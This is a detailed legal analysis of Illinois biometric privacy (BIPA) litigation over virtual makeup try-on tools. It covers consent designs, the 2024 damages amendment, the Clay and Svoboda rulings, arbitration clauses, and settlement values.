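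According to Judge Manish Shah, who heard the case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, a shopper who clicked "Try It On" saw a box with a notice that the site would use her image for "the virtual try-on experience" and to help her choose products. The box linked to the privacy policy and had two buttons, one for a live camera and one for uploading a photo. The live camera button turned on her camera immediately.

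The box gave a purpose only for Kukovec's "image." It did not mention face geometry or how long the company would keep anything, and neither button asked her to agree to a scan. She claimed under section 15(b) that she had received no proper notice and signed no release, and under section 15(a) that Estée Lauder had published no retention policy.

In November 2022 Shah let both claims go ahead. Estée Lauder had argued that Illinois courts had no jurisdiction over it, since the tool worked the same way everywhere, and that Kukovec had not plausibly alleged any collection of face geometry. Shah found that the tool helped sell makeup to people in Illinois, with an "add to cart" button on the same screen. He also found it reasonable to infer that a tool must collect biometric data if it locates the shape and features of a face to place makeup on it. Estée Lauder did not argue that the box satisfied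 BIPA, so *Kukovec* did not decide whether the wording was adequate, though the wording would be hard to defend.

Shah dismissed the claim that Estée Lauder had acted recklessly or intentionally, because the complaint alleged no facts about the company's state of mind, such as knowledge of BIPA's requirements. The negligence claim needed no such facts, because in Illinois violating a statutory standard of care is prima facie evidence of negligence.

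Maatman, Tsonis and Bonner conclude in *Illinois Federal Court Rejects Efforts To Dismiss BIPA Claims* that try-on tools expose companies to costly litigation "even when they take steps to notify consumers." This slightly overstates the steps Estée Lauder took, since its notice did not mention the face scan.

### Four ways of asking

The minimal approach to consent is to rely on the camera permission alone. A shopper at The Lip Bar, a cosmetics company, clicked "LIVE CAMERA" and her camera came on, according to *The Lip Bar’s ‘Virtual Try-On’ Tool Unlawfully Captures Illinois Users’ Facial Scans*, a summary of a 2023 complaint. AS Beauty's site allegedly had no "approval, agreement, or confirmation process" (*AS Beauty Group Hit with Biometric Privacy Lawsuit in Illinois*). Browser makers set the standard wording of camera requests, so a retailer that wants to mention face geometry has to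 do it elsewhere.

Other companies put the notice in a privacy policy. Marvalace Garrett sued Mary Kay in June 2021 over its MirrorMe app, accusing the company of "burying" a clause about biometric data in its online policy, according to Biometric Update's *Try on facial recognition apps land cosmetics firms in court*. A shopper who never opens the policy learns nothing from even a well-written clause, and she has not signed anything.

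Some brands publish a detailed notice but treat use of the tool as consent. L’Oréal Paris' *Skin Genius Information Notice*, which covers a tool that analyses skin from a selfie, acknowledges that facial landmarks "might qualify as biometric data" and states that users consent by using the tool. Maybelline's *Foundation Finder Biometric Information Notice* and Laura Geller's *Virtual Try On Information Policy* have nearly the same wording. These notices are far more detailed than the Too Faced box. Whether users have signed them depends on whether the site makes them tap an agreement before the scan.

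A pop-up with an "accept" button records the user's agreement, but it does not make up for an incomplete notice. Meta's 2022 prompt for face effects in Texas, for example, gave no time limit.

The most complete consent design is a separate biometric consent screen. Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts' *Lipsticks and Lawsuits* (2025) reports that the makeup brand Charlotte Tilbury offered shade-finding tools from 2019 to 2023. Users sued in 2022, alleging that the site had asked for camera access without disclosing that it scanned their faces. Charlotte Tilbury's *Biometric Processing Notice* (2023), still on its website in July 2026, requires users to agree before they open the tools. It states that by agreeing, "you are providing your consent to the processing of biometric data." Users may refuse, and they can withdraw consent later by email.

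| Design | Tells her about the face scan | Gives purpose and length | Gets a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera permission alone | No | No | No |
| Link to a privacy policy | Only if she opens it and it covers the scan | Only if she opens it and it covers both | No |
| Pop-up with "accept" | Depends on the text | Often a purpose without a length | Yes, if the text covers the scan |
| Separate biometric screen | Yes | Yes, if it gives a period or an end point | Yes |

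### What the 2024 amendment settled

BIPA originally required "informed written consent" without specifying whether a tap on a screen counted as written. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0769*, in force since 2 August 2024, added "electronic signature" to the definition of a written release. An electronic signature is any electronic sound, symbol or process that a person attaches to a record "with the intent to sign the record."

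Tapping "I agree" beneath a notice easily fits that definition, but tapping "live camera" does not, because the shopper means to switch on a camera. Consent by use has the same problem, since someone who uploads a selfie to find her foundation shade probably doesn't think she is signing anything.

Lawyers describe the amendment differently. *Illinois Governor Signs BIPA Amendment Into Law* (Workplace Privacy Report, 2024) describes it as "clarifying" that an electronic signature is valid, while an analysis on JD Supra describes it as expanding the ways to obtain consent. The difference matters for taps made before August 2024. If the amendment only clarified the law, those taps were already valid releases. If it expanded the law, a shopper can argue that an earlier tap was not written consent, even if the company's notice was perfect.

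The amendment did not change the first two steps of section 15(b), so a signature on a notice that omits the retention period is still not enough. Section 15(b) separately requires a company to inform people before collecting their biometric data. That requirement should defeat an argument that a signature need not be informed because the new definition lists "electronic signature" as an alternative to "informed written consent."

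### Terms that send shoppers to arbitration

Many websites' terms require customers to take disputes to arbitration, a private hearing before a neutral decision-maker instead of a judge. Estée Lauder tried to hold Kukovec to Too Faced's terms, which called for confidential arbitration in New York and barred class actions.

The outcome depended on page design. Courts usually enforce "clickwrap" terms, which a customer accepts by ticking a box or clicking a button. They examine more closely "browsewrap" terms, which are meant to bind anyone who keeps using the site. Too Faced used clickwrap for new accounts and payments, but Kukovec had visited only browsewrap pages. The link to the terms was at the very bottom of those pages, among fifteen links to other pages and six to social media. Shah found that a shopper could easily use the tool without seeing the link.

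Estée Lauder also argued that Kukovec must have known about such terms because she had filed similar suits against TikTok and L'Oréal, the L'Oréal suit on the same day as this one. Shah replied that having seen terms on other websites did not tell her what Estée Lauder's terms contained.

His reasoning creates a problem for shoppers with accounts. In the MAC case, Fiza Javid's account helped her argue that the company could identify her. But shoppers often tick a box accepting the terms when they open an account, and if those terms include an arbitration clause, they may be unable to make that argument in court.

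A try-on supplier may not be able to rely on the retailer's arbitration clause, so it could face a class action in court over scans for which the retailer can insist on arbitration. In 2021 the Seventh Circuit refused to send claims against Onfido, which supplied identity checks for the online marketplace OfferUp, to arbitration, according to JURIST's *US federal appeals court rejects software company’s bid to send facial data* (2021). Mitek, which verified drivers for the car rental service HyreCar, lost on a similar point even though HyreCar's clause extended to "beneficiaries" of its services, according to Carlton Fields' *Seventh Circuit Affirms District Court Decision Refusing to Refer Putative Class Action*.

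### Children

The plaintiff in the Seventh Circuit case *K.F.C. v. Snap Inc.* (2022) joined Snapchat at 11 by lying about her age, as the app's minimum age was 13. She accepted terms that included an arbitration clause and kept using the app after she turned 13. While under 18, she sued under BIPA through her guardian, alleging that some of Snapchat's features amounted to facial recognition.

She argued that a child cannot form a contract, so there was no agreement to arbitrate. Judge Frank Easterbrook disagreed. Illinois treats a child's contract as voidable, not void, so she can keep or reject it when she comes of age. Her age was therefore a defence to an existing contract, and the terms left defences to the arbitrator. The arbitrator, not a court, would also decide whether BIPA covers Snapchat's features.

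A child may be able to sue in court if a parent accepted the terms for her, even though she may have to arbitrate if she accepted them herself. In *Coatney v. Ancestry.com DNA* (2024), a case under Illinois's genetic privacy law, the Seventh Circuit held that children were not parties to arbitration agreements their guardians had entered, according to Duane Morris.

For consent to the scan, Illinois's *740 ILCS 14/15* allows a person's "legally authorized representative" to receive the notice and sign the release. The Act neither defines that phrase nor sets an age at which a young person can sign for herself. The phrase most naturally covers a parent or legal guardian, and probably not a babysitter or a friend's mother at a sleepover.

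Under the reasoning in *K.F.C.*, a teenager may also be able to cancel her own release when she turns 18, though no court appears to have decided this. The federal children's privacy rule does not fill the gap because it covers only children under 13. Macy's requires try-on users to be at least 13, which still admits users aged 13 to 17, although it also warns that the service may be unavailable in Illinois. A company that wants to be safe in Illinois would get a parent's release for anyone under 18.

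### "We do not store your image"

BIPA requires a retention policy that sets the deadline for deleting biometric data at the end of the initial purpose or three years after the last interaction, whichever comes first. Many try-on sites instead post a sentence about not storing pictures.

A company can delete a user's selfie and still keep facial data taken from it. L'Oréal Paris deletes a Skin Genius selfie from its cloud server, generally within seconds of finishing the analysis. It keeps the coordinates of the facial landmarks for as long as it has a business need, up to three years after the user's last interaction. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) excludes photographs but may cover those coordinates.

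Whether this meets the deadline depends on what the "initial purpose" was. If it was to show a user her skin results, that purpose is fulfilled when she sees them. L'Oréal Paris can argue that its notice also lists improving the tool and its algorithm as purposes. If a court accepts that open-ended purpose, only the three-year limit would set a deadline for deletion.

Several notices contradict themselves. Laura Geller's policy says that the user's selfie goes to a cloud server, but under "Data Retention" it says that "No images are sent to a cloud-based server or saved." It also contains stray square brackets, apparently left over from a template. Lys Beauty's *Biometric Data Policy and Notice* says that the company and its partners "collect, store, and use" data points on the face, but two sentences later it says that they do not store the measurements. According to its statement in ConsumerAffairs'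 *If you use Virtual Try On software your face and body images*, Fittingbox told users that it processes their image live but does not "process" their image.

A company that never has the data does not need a retention schedule, but it could lose that defence because of these contradictions. If a shopper's lawyer can quote the company's own notice as evidence that the selfie reaches a server, the company will struggle to get the case dismissed by arguing that everything stayed on the phone.

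Zenni, an online glasses shop, publishes a specific retention period in its *Notice of Collection of Facial Information*. Customers can save their face data for the next visit, and Zenni says it deletes the data three years after the last try-on or within 30 days of a deletion request, whichever is earlier. BIPA's three-year limit runs from the customer's last interaction of any kind, which can't be earlier than the last try-on, so Zenni's limit is at least as strict. In the same notice, Zenni denies that the data is biometric, which lets it keep its legal defence while complying with much of the rule.

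Charlotte Tilbury's deletion schedule omits the three-year limit, probably through a copying error. It should give two deadlines, but it repeats the first, which is that the company will destroy the data when the initial purpose has been satisfied. This changes little for a scan that ends with the session. It matters more if the company holds face data with a session that a user saves to her account, because that purpose has no natural end.

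### Why retention claims leave federal court

Plaintiffs in federal court need a concrete injury. In *Bryant v. Compass Group* (2020), the Seventh Circuit held that scanning someone without a consent notice causes such an injury. But the duty to publish a retention policy is owed to the public at large, so breaking it does not injure any particular person. Later that year, in *Fox v. Dakkota Integrated Systems*, the court allowed a section 15(a) claim by a worker who alleged that her former employer had kept her hand scan after she left.

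Try-on plaintiffs usually know only that they could find no retention policy. Judge Denise Cote of the Southern District of New York dismissed the retention claim in *Theriot v. Louis Vuitton North America, Inc.* (2022) for that reason. The shoppers had not alleged that Louis Vuitton kept their data too long, so they had no injury of their own. She did not decide whether the company possessed the scans. Two months later, in the Christian Dior sunglasses case, a Chicago judge found an injury because the plaintiff had alleged unlawful retention, according to Duane Morris, but Dior won on the health care exemption.

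When a plaintiff lacks federal standing, a federal court dismisses a claim filed there, as in *Theriot*, but sends the claim back if the company moved it from state court. In disputes over sending a case back, the plaintiff argues that she has not been injured, and the company insists that she has. Doolittle and Carosio (2020), in *Another BIPA Case Remanded Back to State Court for Lack of Standing*, called this odd reversal of roles "a common refrain."

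Plaintiffs ask federal courts to send section 15(a) claims back to Illinois courts because *Rosenbach* lets them sue there without showing harm. Plaintiffs asked to send back only that claim in two suits against Google, *Marquez v. Google* in the Northern District of Illinois and *Farwell v. Google, LLC* (2023). If a judge agrees, the company has to defend the consent claim in federal court and the retention claim in state court, over the same scan. Publishing a deletion schedule is a cheap way to avoid that.

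### A consent flow for Illinois

Suppose a retailer offers a lipstick try-on whose supplier computes the shopper's face mesh on its own server. The retailer wants to comply with BIPA without arguing about whether the mesh is covered. It could show her the following screens:

1. **Who is in the picture.** "Are you 18 or over, and will yours be the only face on camera?" If she is under 18, a parent or guardian has to complete the next two screens for her. If a friend is with her, each of them signs.
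2. **The notice.** "To place lipstick on your lips, we and our supplier will collect a scan of your face geometry. Your video goes to our supplier's server, which makes the scan. We use the scan only to show you products. Our supplier deletes the video and the scan when you close this tool, and within one hour at the latest." A link leads to the published retention policy, which gives the same deadlines.
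3. **The release.** "I agree that the retailer and its supplier may collect, store and use a scan of my face geometry, and share it with each other, for the purpose and time described above." The box starts unticked. The buttons read "Sign and continue" and "No thanks, show me a model," in the same size.
4. **The camera.** Only now does the browser ask for camera access.
5. **The end.** When she closes the tool, a line confirms that the supplier has deleted the video and the scan.

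The second screen covers the first two steps of section 15(b), and the third screen covers the release. The words about sharing cover the transfer between the two companies, which section 15(d) allows with her consent. The retailer should record the time of her signature and the version of the text she saw, but no face data. Section 15(b) does not require the retailer to check that she read the notice, although a plaintiff could argue that consent is not "informed" if the design encourages people to skip the text.

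BIPA does not require a separate screen for the release, but keeping it apart from the terms of use makes it easier to prove what a shopper agreed to. The FTC required that separation of Everalbum. The text must also stay accurate. If the supplier starts keeping scans to train its software, the retailer needs a new notice and a new signature before the next scan.

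## 2023 to 2026: Damages, class actions and the price of settlement

BIPA sets damages of $1,000 or $5,000 "for each violation," but the 2008 text gave no deadline for suing and no rule for counting violations. In February 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled on the deadline in one case and nearly settled how to count violations in another. Workers who had scanned their fingers brought both cases and won.

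In *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers*, a trucking company argued that workers had one year to sue, the limit Illinois sets for claims about publishing private matters. A lower court had applied a one-year limit to some BIPA duties, including the restrictions on disclosure, and a five-year limit to the rest. The Illinois Supreme Court applied five years to all of them. The class in the Amazon try-on case, filed in September 2021, therefore reaches back to September 2016.

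*Cothron v. White Castle* came two weeks later. Latrina Cothron managed a White Castle restaurant and scanned her finger to use its computers. The company argued that her only claim arose at her first scan after BIPA took effect in 2008, which would have made her suit too late. The court held, by four votes to three, that a new claim arises with every scan or transmission. The dissenters thought a person loses control of her fingerprint only once, at the first scan. White Castle estimated that damages for the whole class could exceed $17 billion. The majority said excessive damages were a matter for the legislature and suggested that it make its intent clear.

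The "every scan" rule in *Cothron* is a poor fit for face tracking. A worker scans a finger a few times a day, but a live try-on locates the shopper's lips in frame after frame. If every frame counted as a scan, 20 seconds of video at 30 frames per second would make 600 violations, worth $600,000 at the negligent rate. No court appears to have gone that far, but the rule's wording does not obviously exclude it.

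### One recovery per person and method

Lawmakers amended the statute in August 2024 in response to the court's ruling. Repeated scans of one person for the same biometric data "using the same method of collection" now count as a single violation of section 15(b), and that person is entitled to "at most, one recovery." The same limit applies under section 15(d) to repeated disclosures of that data to the same recipient.

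*Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* (2026), by Duffy, Ortiz and Moore, three lawyers for businesses, describes gaps in the cap. A person might be able to recover a second time if a company uses a second method of collection or shares the data with a second recipient. The amendment does not expressly limit recovery for a missing retention policy, for profiting from biometric data or for careless security, and it does not affect claims for actual damages, lawyers' fees or injunctions.

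Suppose one shopper tries on ten lipsticks without first signing a release, and 160,000 others do the same. The table counts only the consent claim and treats each try-on as one scan.

| Rule | One shopper, $1,000 rate | One shopper, $5,000 rate | 160,000 shoppers, $1,000 rate | 160,000 shoppers, $5,000 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every scan counts | $10,000 | $50,000 | $1.6 billion | $8 billion |
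| One recovery per person | $1,000 | $5,000 | $160 million | $800 million |
| One recovery per method, two methods each | $2,000 | $10,000 | $320 million | $1.6 billion |

Ten try-ons per shopper is an assumption, and the first row changes in proportion to it. The second row does not depend on the number of try-ons, which is the main effect of the amendment. A successful claim over the missing retention policy could add at least one more award per shopper to every row.

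A judge could also award less than any of these sums. Under BIPA, a winning party "may recover" damages, and the majority in *Cothron* read "may" as giving trial judges discretion. They wrote that a judge in a class action could choose an amount that deters future violations without destroying the business.

### *Clay* applies the cap to old scans

The 2024 amendment did not state whether it covered lawsuits already under way. Most of the federal trial judges in Chicago who considered this held that it did not. On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit reversed three such rulings in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, said the railroad had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times as he entered and left its sites. At $5,000 a scan, he could have claimed $7.5 million. The other two plaintiffs had used time clocks that read a finger or hand, and one of them was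 suing on behalf of a class, with billions of dollars at stake.

Chief Judge Michael Brennan began with the default rule that when Illinois lawmakers do not say whether a change in the law applies to the past, courts apply procedural changes to pending cases and substantive changes only to later conduct. A substantive change alters people's rights and duties or determines when someone has a claim. Illinois courts treat a change that affects only the remedy as procedural, unless it creates an entirely new remedy.

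The judge then found that the amendment changes only the remedy. Lawmakers put it in section 20, which deals with damages, and did not change the duties in section 15 or the right to sue. The operative words concern what a person is "entitled to" recover. Judges could already award less than the full sum, so no plaintiff had been guaranteed a payment for each scan.

The plaintiffs' best argument rested on the amendment's words "a single violation." If *Cothron* meant that each scan was a violation, the amendment had turned thousands of violations into one. A federal trial judge had written in an earlier case that whether someone was injured once or a thousand times "strikes the Court as a matter of substance." Brennan answered that section 15 never uses the word "violation," and that the state court in *Cothron* was deciding when claims arise in order to determine whether the suit was late.

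This is the weakest step in Brennan's reasoning, because he conceded that the state court had used "claim" and "violation" interchangeably. Less than four months earlier, Judge Scudder of the same appeals court had written in the Amazon case that a separate statutory *violation* generally accrues with every scan. Brennan's other points hold up without this step, especially the amendment's placement in the damages section. Illinois precedent also helped him, since the state's supreme court had applied the repeal of a triple-damages rule to a pending case in 1999.

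### Do Illinois courts agree?

*Clay* has not settled the question, because it binds federal judges in Illinois but not state judges. The Seventh Circuit was only predicting what the Illinois Supreme Court would do. It had sent its question in *Cothron* to that court, but declined to do so in *Clay* because it considered the state's rules clear enough already.

State trial judges have disagreed about whether the amendment applies to cases filed before it. In October 2024 Judge Catherine Schneider moved a worker's case, *Ballard v. Freedman Seating*, out of the division of the Cook County court that hears claims above $30,000. She appears to have accepted that the amendment applied to the pending suit, according to Nixon Peabody's *BIPA Reform Bill applies to previously filed cases* (2024). But the trial judge in *Clay*, quoted in Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Certifies Interlocutory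 Appeal To Seventh Circuit*, relied on state as well as federal rulings against applying the cap retroactively. No Illinois appellate court had decided the question by early May 2026, according to Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

*Clay* may also push more cases into state courts, which are free to ignore it. A federal court can hear most individual claims under state law only if more than $75,000 is at stake, and most class actions only if more than $5 million is. On the consent claim alone, a shopper limited to one recovery can't reach $75,000, and a class of 1,000 or fewer can't exceed $5 million even at $5,000 each. Judge Elaine Bucklo dismissed one of the three *Clay* suits on this ground in November 2024. By the following March she had changed her mind about the amendment, and the Seventh Circuit then reversed her later view.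 A small cosmetics brand that welcomes *Clay* could therefore have to argue the question again in state court.

The cap matters most for older try-ons. A retailer that scanned the same shopper repeatedly before August 2024 could still face a per-scan claim if an Illinois appellate court rejected *Clay*. Under *Tims*, some of those claims will remain timely until the summer of 2029.

### Are two try-on programs one method?

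Amazon used ModiFace's program for part of the class period and its own for the rest, so a shopper who used both could argue for two recoveries. Lawmakers did not define "method of collection," and no court appears to have decided how it applies to try-on software.

The shopper can point out that different companies wrote the two programs and that the programs may not measure the same points. The condition about method must also exclude something, because lawmakers could have written "one recovery per person" without it. Amazon's own program uses one process for lips and another for glasses, and shoppers can use a live camera or a photo. Taken further, this argument would count three processes, including the other company's, and two kinds of picture. That would make six methods, or $6,000 to $30,000 for one person.

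Amazon would answer that "method" means the way a company takes the data, such as with a camera or a fingerprint reader, regardless of who supplies the software. A shopper uses both programs in much the same way. Amazon can add that lawmakers passed the amendment to stop damages from piling up, and that damages would pile up again if each software update started a new count.

Amazon's reading seems better for the two lipstick programs, where the shopper does the same thing and the software looks for the same feature. Glasses are a harder case because the cap applies only when a company takes the *same* biometric identifier, and a set of points around the eyes and nose arguably isn't the same as an outline of the lips.

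Both sides would have an awkward shift in position to explain. The shoppers would now be stressing differences in the software, though to win certification they had to show that it raised the same questions for everyone. Amazon would want to call the two programs the same, after giving the trial judge evidence of how they differ.

### *Svoboda v. Amazon*

Tanya Svoboda sued Amazon in an Illinois state court, and Amazon moved the case to federal court. Antonella Ortiz Colosi joined in May 2022. They claim that Amazon collected face geometry without notice or a release and published no retention policy.

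On 30 March 2024 Judge Jorge Alonso of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois certified a class of everyone who had used a try-on feature on Amazon's mobile site or app while in Illinois on or after 7 September 2016. He excluded people who had used it only in model mode or only for hair colour.

That exclusion made the two women's records a problem. Colosi testified that she had tried on makeup in four different years, but her only recorded use of the ModiFace program from an Illinois internet address was in model mode, and Amazon had no record of her using its own program in Illinois. The lack of records proves little, because ModiFace's system records a use only if the shopper adds the product to her cart.

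Amazon appealed before trial, arguing that the individual questions outweighed the shared ones and that a class action was not the best way to handle the dispute. It did not dispute that the class was large enough or that its members shared some questions.

Its main point was location. Both sides agreed that BIPA applies only to violations in Illinois, so each class member has to show that she was there when she used the tool. The shoppers proposed to prove this with billing addresses, internet addresses and sworn statements, none of which is reliable by itself. People move, so a billing address may be out of date. Amazon's contractor claims 74% accuracy in placing an internet address within 100 km of the right US city, but an address within 100 km of Chicago could be in Indiana or Wisconsin. The try-on tool works only on mobile devices, and for phones on a mobile network the lowest accuracy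 estimate was 54%.

Judge Scudder, writing for a unanimous panel on 17 December 2025, agreed with Amazon that location was an individual question. He also faulted Alonso for treating location mainly as a question of who belonged to the class, when each member may have to prove it to win. He still upheld the certification because the questions about the software are expensive to answer, need expert evidence and have the same answer for everyone, while a later phase of the case can deal with where each person was. The three kinds of evidence together could show that a shopper was more likely than not in Illinois, and Amazon can challenge any claimant's proof.

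This is persuasive as far as it goes, but it postpones the difficulty. The later phase could be slow if billing addresses and location data conflict for tens of thousands of people, and Alonso can still narrow or dissolve the class.

Amazon also argued that a person with thousands of dollars at stake can sue alone. Scudder accepted that large individual awards weigh against a class action, but nobody had brought a meaningful individual suit against Amazon over the tool, and expert costs were the reason. He also wrote that even total damages of tens of millions of dollars would not rule out a class action. That figure is low, since even one negligent violation per class member would come to about $164 million.

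On 6 March 2026 the court refused to rehear the case, and no judge asked for a vote of the full court. In the Seventh Circuit's *Tanya Svoboda v. Amazon.com Inc* (2026), the panel added a sentence approving Alonso's view that he could set damages for the whole class, for example "on a common per-scan basis." *Clay* made that example out of date 26 days later. A judge can still choose one amount per person, which is simpler because nobody has to count try-ons.

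Amazon told the court on 12 March that it would ask the US Supreme Court to review the certification, and asked the judges to delay returning the case to Alonso, according to Mealey's *Amazon Pledges To Seek High Court Review Of Class Certification* (2026). It had until 4 June to file, or early August with an extension. No petition appears to have been reported since, and no court appears to have ruled on whether Amazon broke the law.

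Certification also carries a risk for the shoppers, because the main questions are common and the whole class wins or loses on them together. Amazon can now argue from the *Samsung* ruling that the face data stayed under the shoppers' control on their phones. If Alonso or a jury agrees, every class member's claim fails.

### What sellers pay to settle

The clearest indication of what face scans can cost a beauty company comes from the New Jersey suit over Skin360, a Neutrogena tool that assessed a user's skin from a selfie. Johnson & Johnson ran the tool before spinning off its consumer business as Kenvue in 2023. Judge Rowland distinguished the Skin360 suit when she dismissed the Aveda case.

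Kenvue agreed to pay $4.7 million to settle the suit over Neutrogena's Skin360 face scans, and the plaintiffs asked for preliminary approval on 17 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kenvue to Pay $4.7 Million to Settle Neutrogena Face Scan Suit* (2026). ID Tech Wire's *Kenvue Agrees to $4.7M BIPA Settlement Over Neutrogena Skin-Scanning App* notes that the company admits no liability. The class covers about 11,000 people who used Skin360 in Illinois between 9 December 2019 and 5 May 2023. Those dates come from the Skin360 BIPA Settlement Administrator's court-authorised notice of 11 September, *You May Be Entitled to a Cash Payment* (2026). The final approval hearing is expected in December 2026.

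Each person who claims would receive an estimated payment of hundreds of dollars, according to settlement papers cited in *$4.7M Neutrogena Settlement to End Class Action Lawsuit over Alleged BIPA Violations*. Assuming fees and costs took a third of the fund, each person would get about $285 if everyone claimed and about $1,700 if 17% did. The settlement also requires the company to delete all the images it obtained from Skin360 assessments in the class period.

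A claims rate of 17% is realistic. According to the law firm Willkie (2022), 16.97% of the 55,309 people notified in *Bryant v. Compass Group*, the vending-machine fingerprint case, returned claim forms, and the plaintiffs' lawyers called that rate "impressive."

Dividing each settlement fund, before fees, by the number of people it covers gives a fairer comparison than the individual payments, which rise when few people claim.

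| Settlement | What the company scanned | Fund | People covered | Fund per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin360 (2026, awaiting final approval) | Selfies for skin assessment | $4.7 million | About 11,000 | About $427 |
| Compass vending machines (2022) | Fingerprints | $6.8 million | 55,309 notified | About $123 |
| Facebook (2021) | Photos for tagging | $650 million | About 7 million | About $93 |
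| Instagram (2023) | Photos, for face recognition | $68.5 million | Up to 4 million | About $17 |

The smallest class got the most per person and the two classes in the millions got the least, probably because a company can pay 11,000 people a good part of $1,000 each but would not pay millions of people at that rate. Size is not the only factor, since Instagram's class was smaller than Facebook's and settled for much less per person. The Amazon class is between the vending-machine and Facebook classes in size. At their per-person rates it would settle for roughly $15 million to $20 million, and at the Skin360 rate for about $70 million. These estimates are crude, because the Facebook and vending-machine cases involved data that companies used to recognise people, and Amazon has a defence about on-device processing that Johnson & Johnson may not have had.

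Kenvue also settled six weeks before *Clay*, when a federal jury might still have counted every scan as a separate violation. Lawyers expect the ruling to lower settlement values, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026). Class actions have continued. In June 2026 a federal judge certified classes of workers against Universal Intermodal, one of the companies that had won in *Clay*, even though some members might have signed consent forms (Law360, *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row*).

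### Why judges threw out the Clearview deal

A company with little cash can offer a stake in its future value instead of a fixed payment. Clearview AI, which built a face search engine from billions of photos copied from websites, offered the people in those photos a 23% stake. A trial judge approved the deal in 2025, but the Seventh Circuit vacated that approval in July 2026.

The judges objected that no representative of the nationwide class had signalled agreement to a deal with such "meager" benefits, Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports. They also thought the terms served largely to preserve the lawyers' chance of a large payout, according to Bilyk's *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say* (2026).

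The first objection matters to try-on sellers that want a nationwide settlement. Illinois users can recover at least $1,000 each if they win, while most users elsewhere have no comparable right to sue. A lawyer negotiating for both groups may trade away one group's claims to improve the other's terms. TikTok's settlement addressed this by giving Illinois users six shares each and everyone else one. After the Clearview ruling, a seller would be wise to make sure someone from each group has agreed to the split.

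### Do fixed damages deter, or mostly pay lawyers?

Supporters of fixed damages argue that any loss from a face scan is hard to prove. Without a fixed sum, they say, a shopper whose lip outline reaches a server would have no reason to sue, and the company would have little reason to ask her permission. Scudder gave Amazon a similar answer, writing that Illinois lawmakers were entitled to set a dollar amount for misuse of biometric data and that sanctions may deter future violations.

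Some companies changed their behaviour after they were sued. Snap added a consent notice for Illinois users before it settled, and Charlotte Tilbury added a full biometric consent screen. But a suit filed against MAC in 2025, 17 years after BIPA took effect, alleges that the company was still scanning shoppers without asking. The threat of damages seems to have worked better on companies that had already been sued.

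The plaintiffs in *Clay* warned that the cap would remove the financial reason to stop. Once a company has scanned a customer unlawfully, further scans by the same method cost it nothing more in fixed damages. Brennan replied that any change to a remedy affects behaviour, which answers the plaintiffs' legal argument but not their practical concern. That concern applies more to employers, who scan the same staff every day, than to try-on sellers, who keep attracting new customers. Each new customer could add $1,000 or $5,000 in damages.

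Plaintiffs' lawyers have used the threat of "annihilative damages" to inflate their settlement demands since *Cothron*, according to *BIPA amendment precluding per scan recovery held retroactive*, a defence-side analysis on Mondaq. BIPA's fixed damages also don't vary with the harm done, so a shopper whose lip coordinates were on a server for a second can claim the same $1,000 as someone whose face template a company kept for years.

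Lawyers received 15% of Facebook's settlement fund, and fees and costs took about 35% of Google's, while most people covered by the Facebook deal never filed a claim. Enforcement by a public official has not been cheaper. Texas's outside lawyers were due up to about 16% of Meta's $1.4 billion settlement, and the Texans whose faces Meta had measured got nothing. On the available figures, the stronger complaint against BIPA is that the sums bear little relation to harm. The 2024 cap and judges' power to award less both reduce that problem while leaving the suits financially worth bringing.

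Arbitration may now matter more than the amount of damages. Law360's *Amazon Revives Arbitration Clause, Bars Class Actions* reported in August 2026 that Amazon's new terms send most customer claims to binding arbitration and prohibit class actions. They seem unlikely to undo the class in *Svoboda*, but a shopper who first uses the try-on tool today would probably have to bring her claim alone. With one recovery of $1,000 to $5,000, she could not pay for the kind of expert work that *Svoboda* needed, unless a lawyer filed thousands of similar claims at once. Amazon dropped its previous arbitration clause in 2021, a few months before Svoboda sued, after lawyers had filed more than 75,000 individual demands over recordings made by its Echo speakers.
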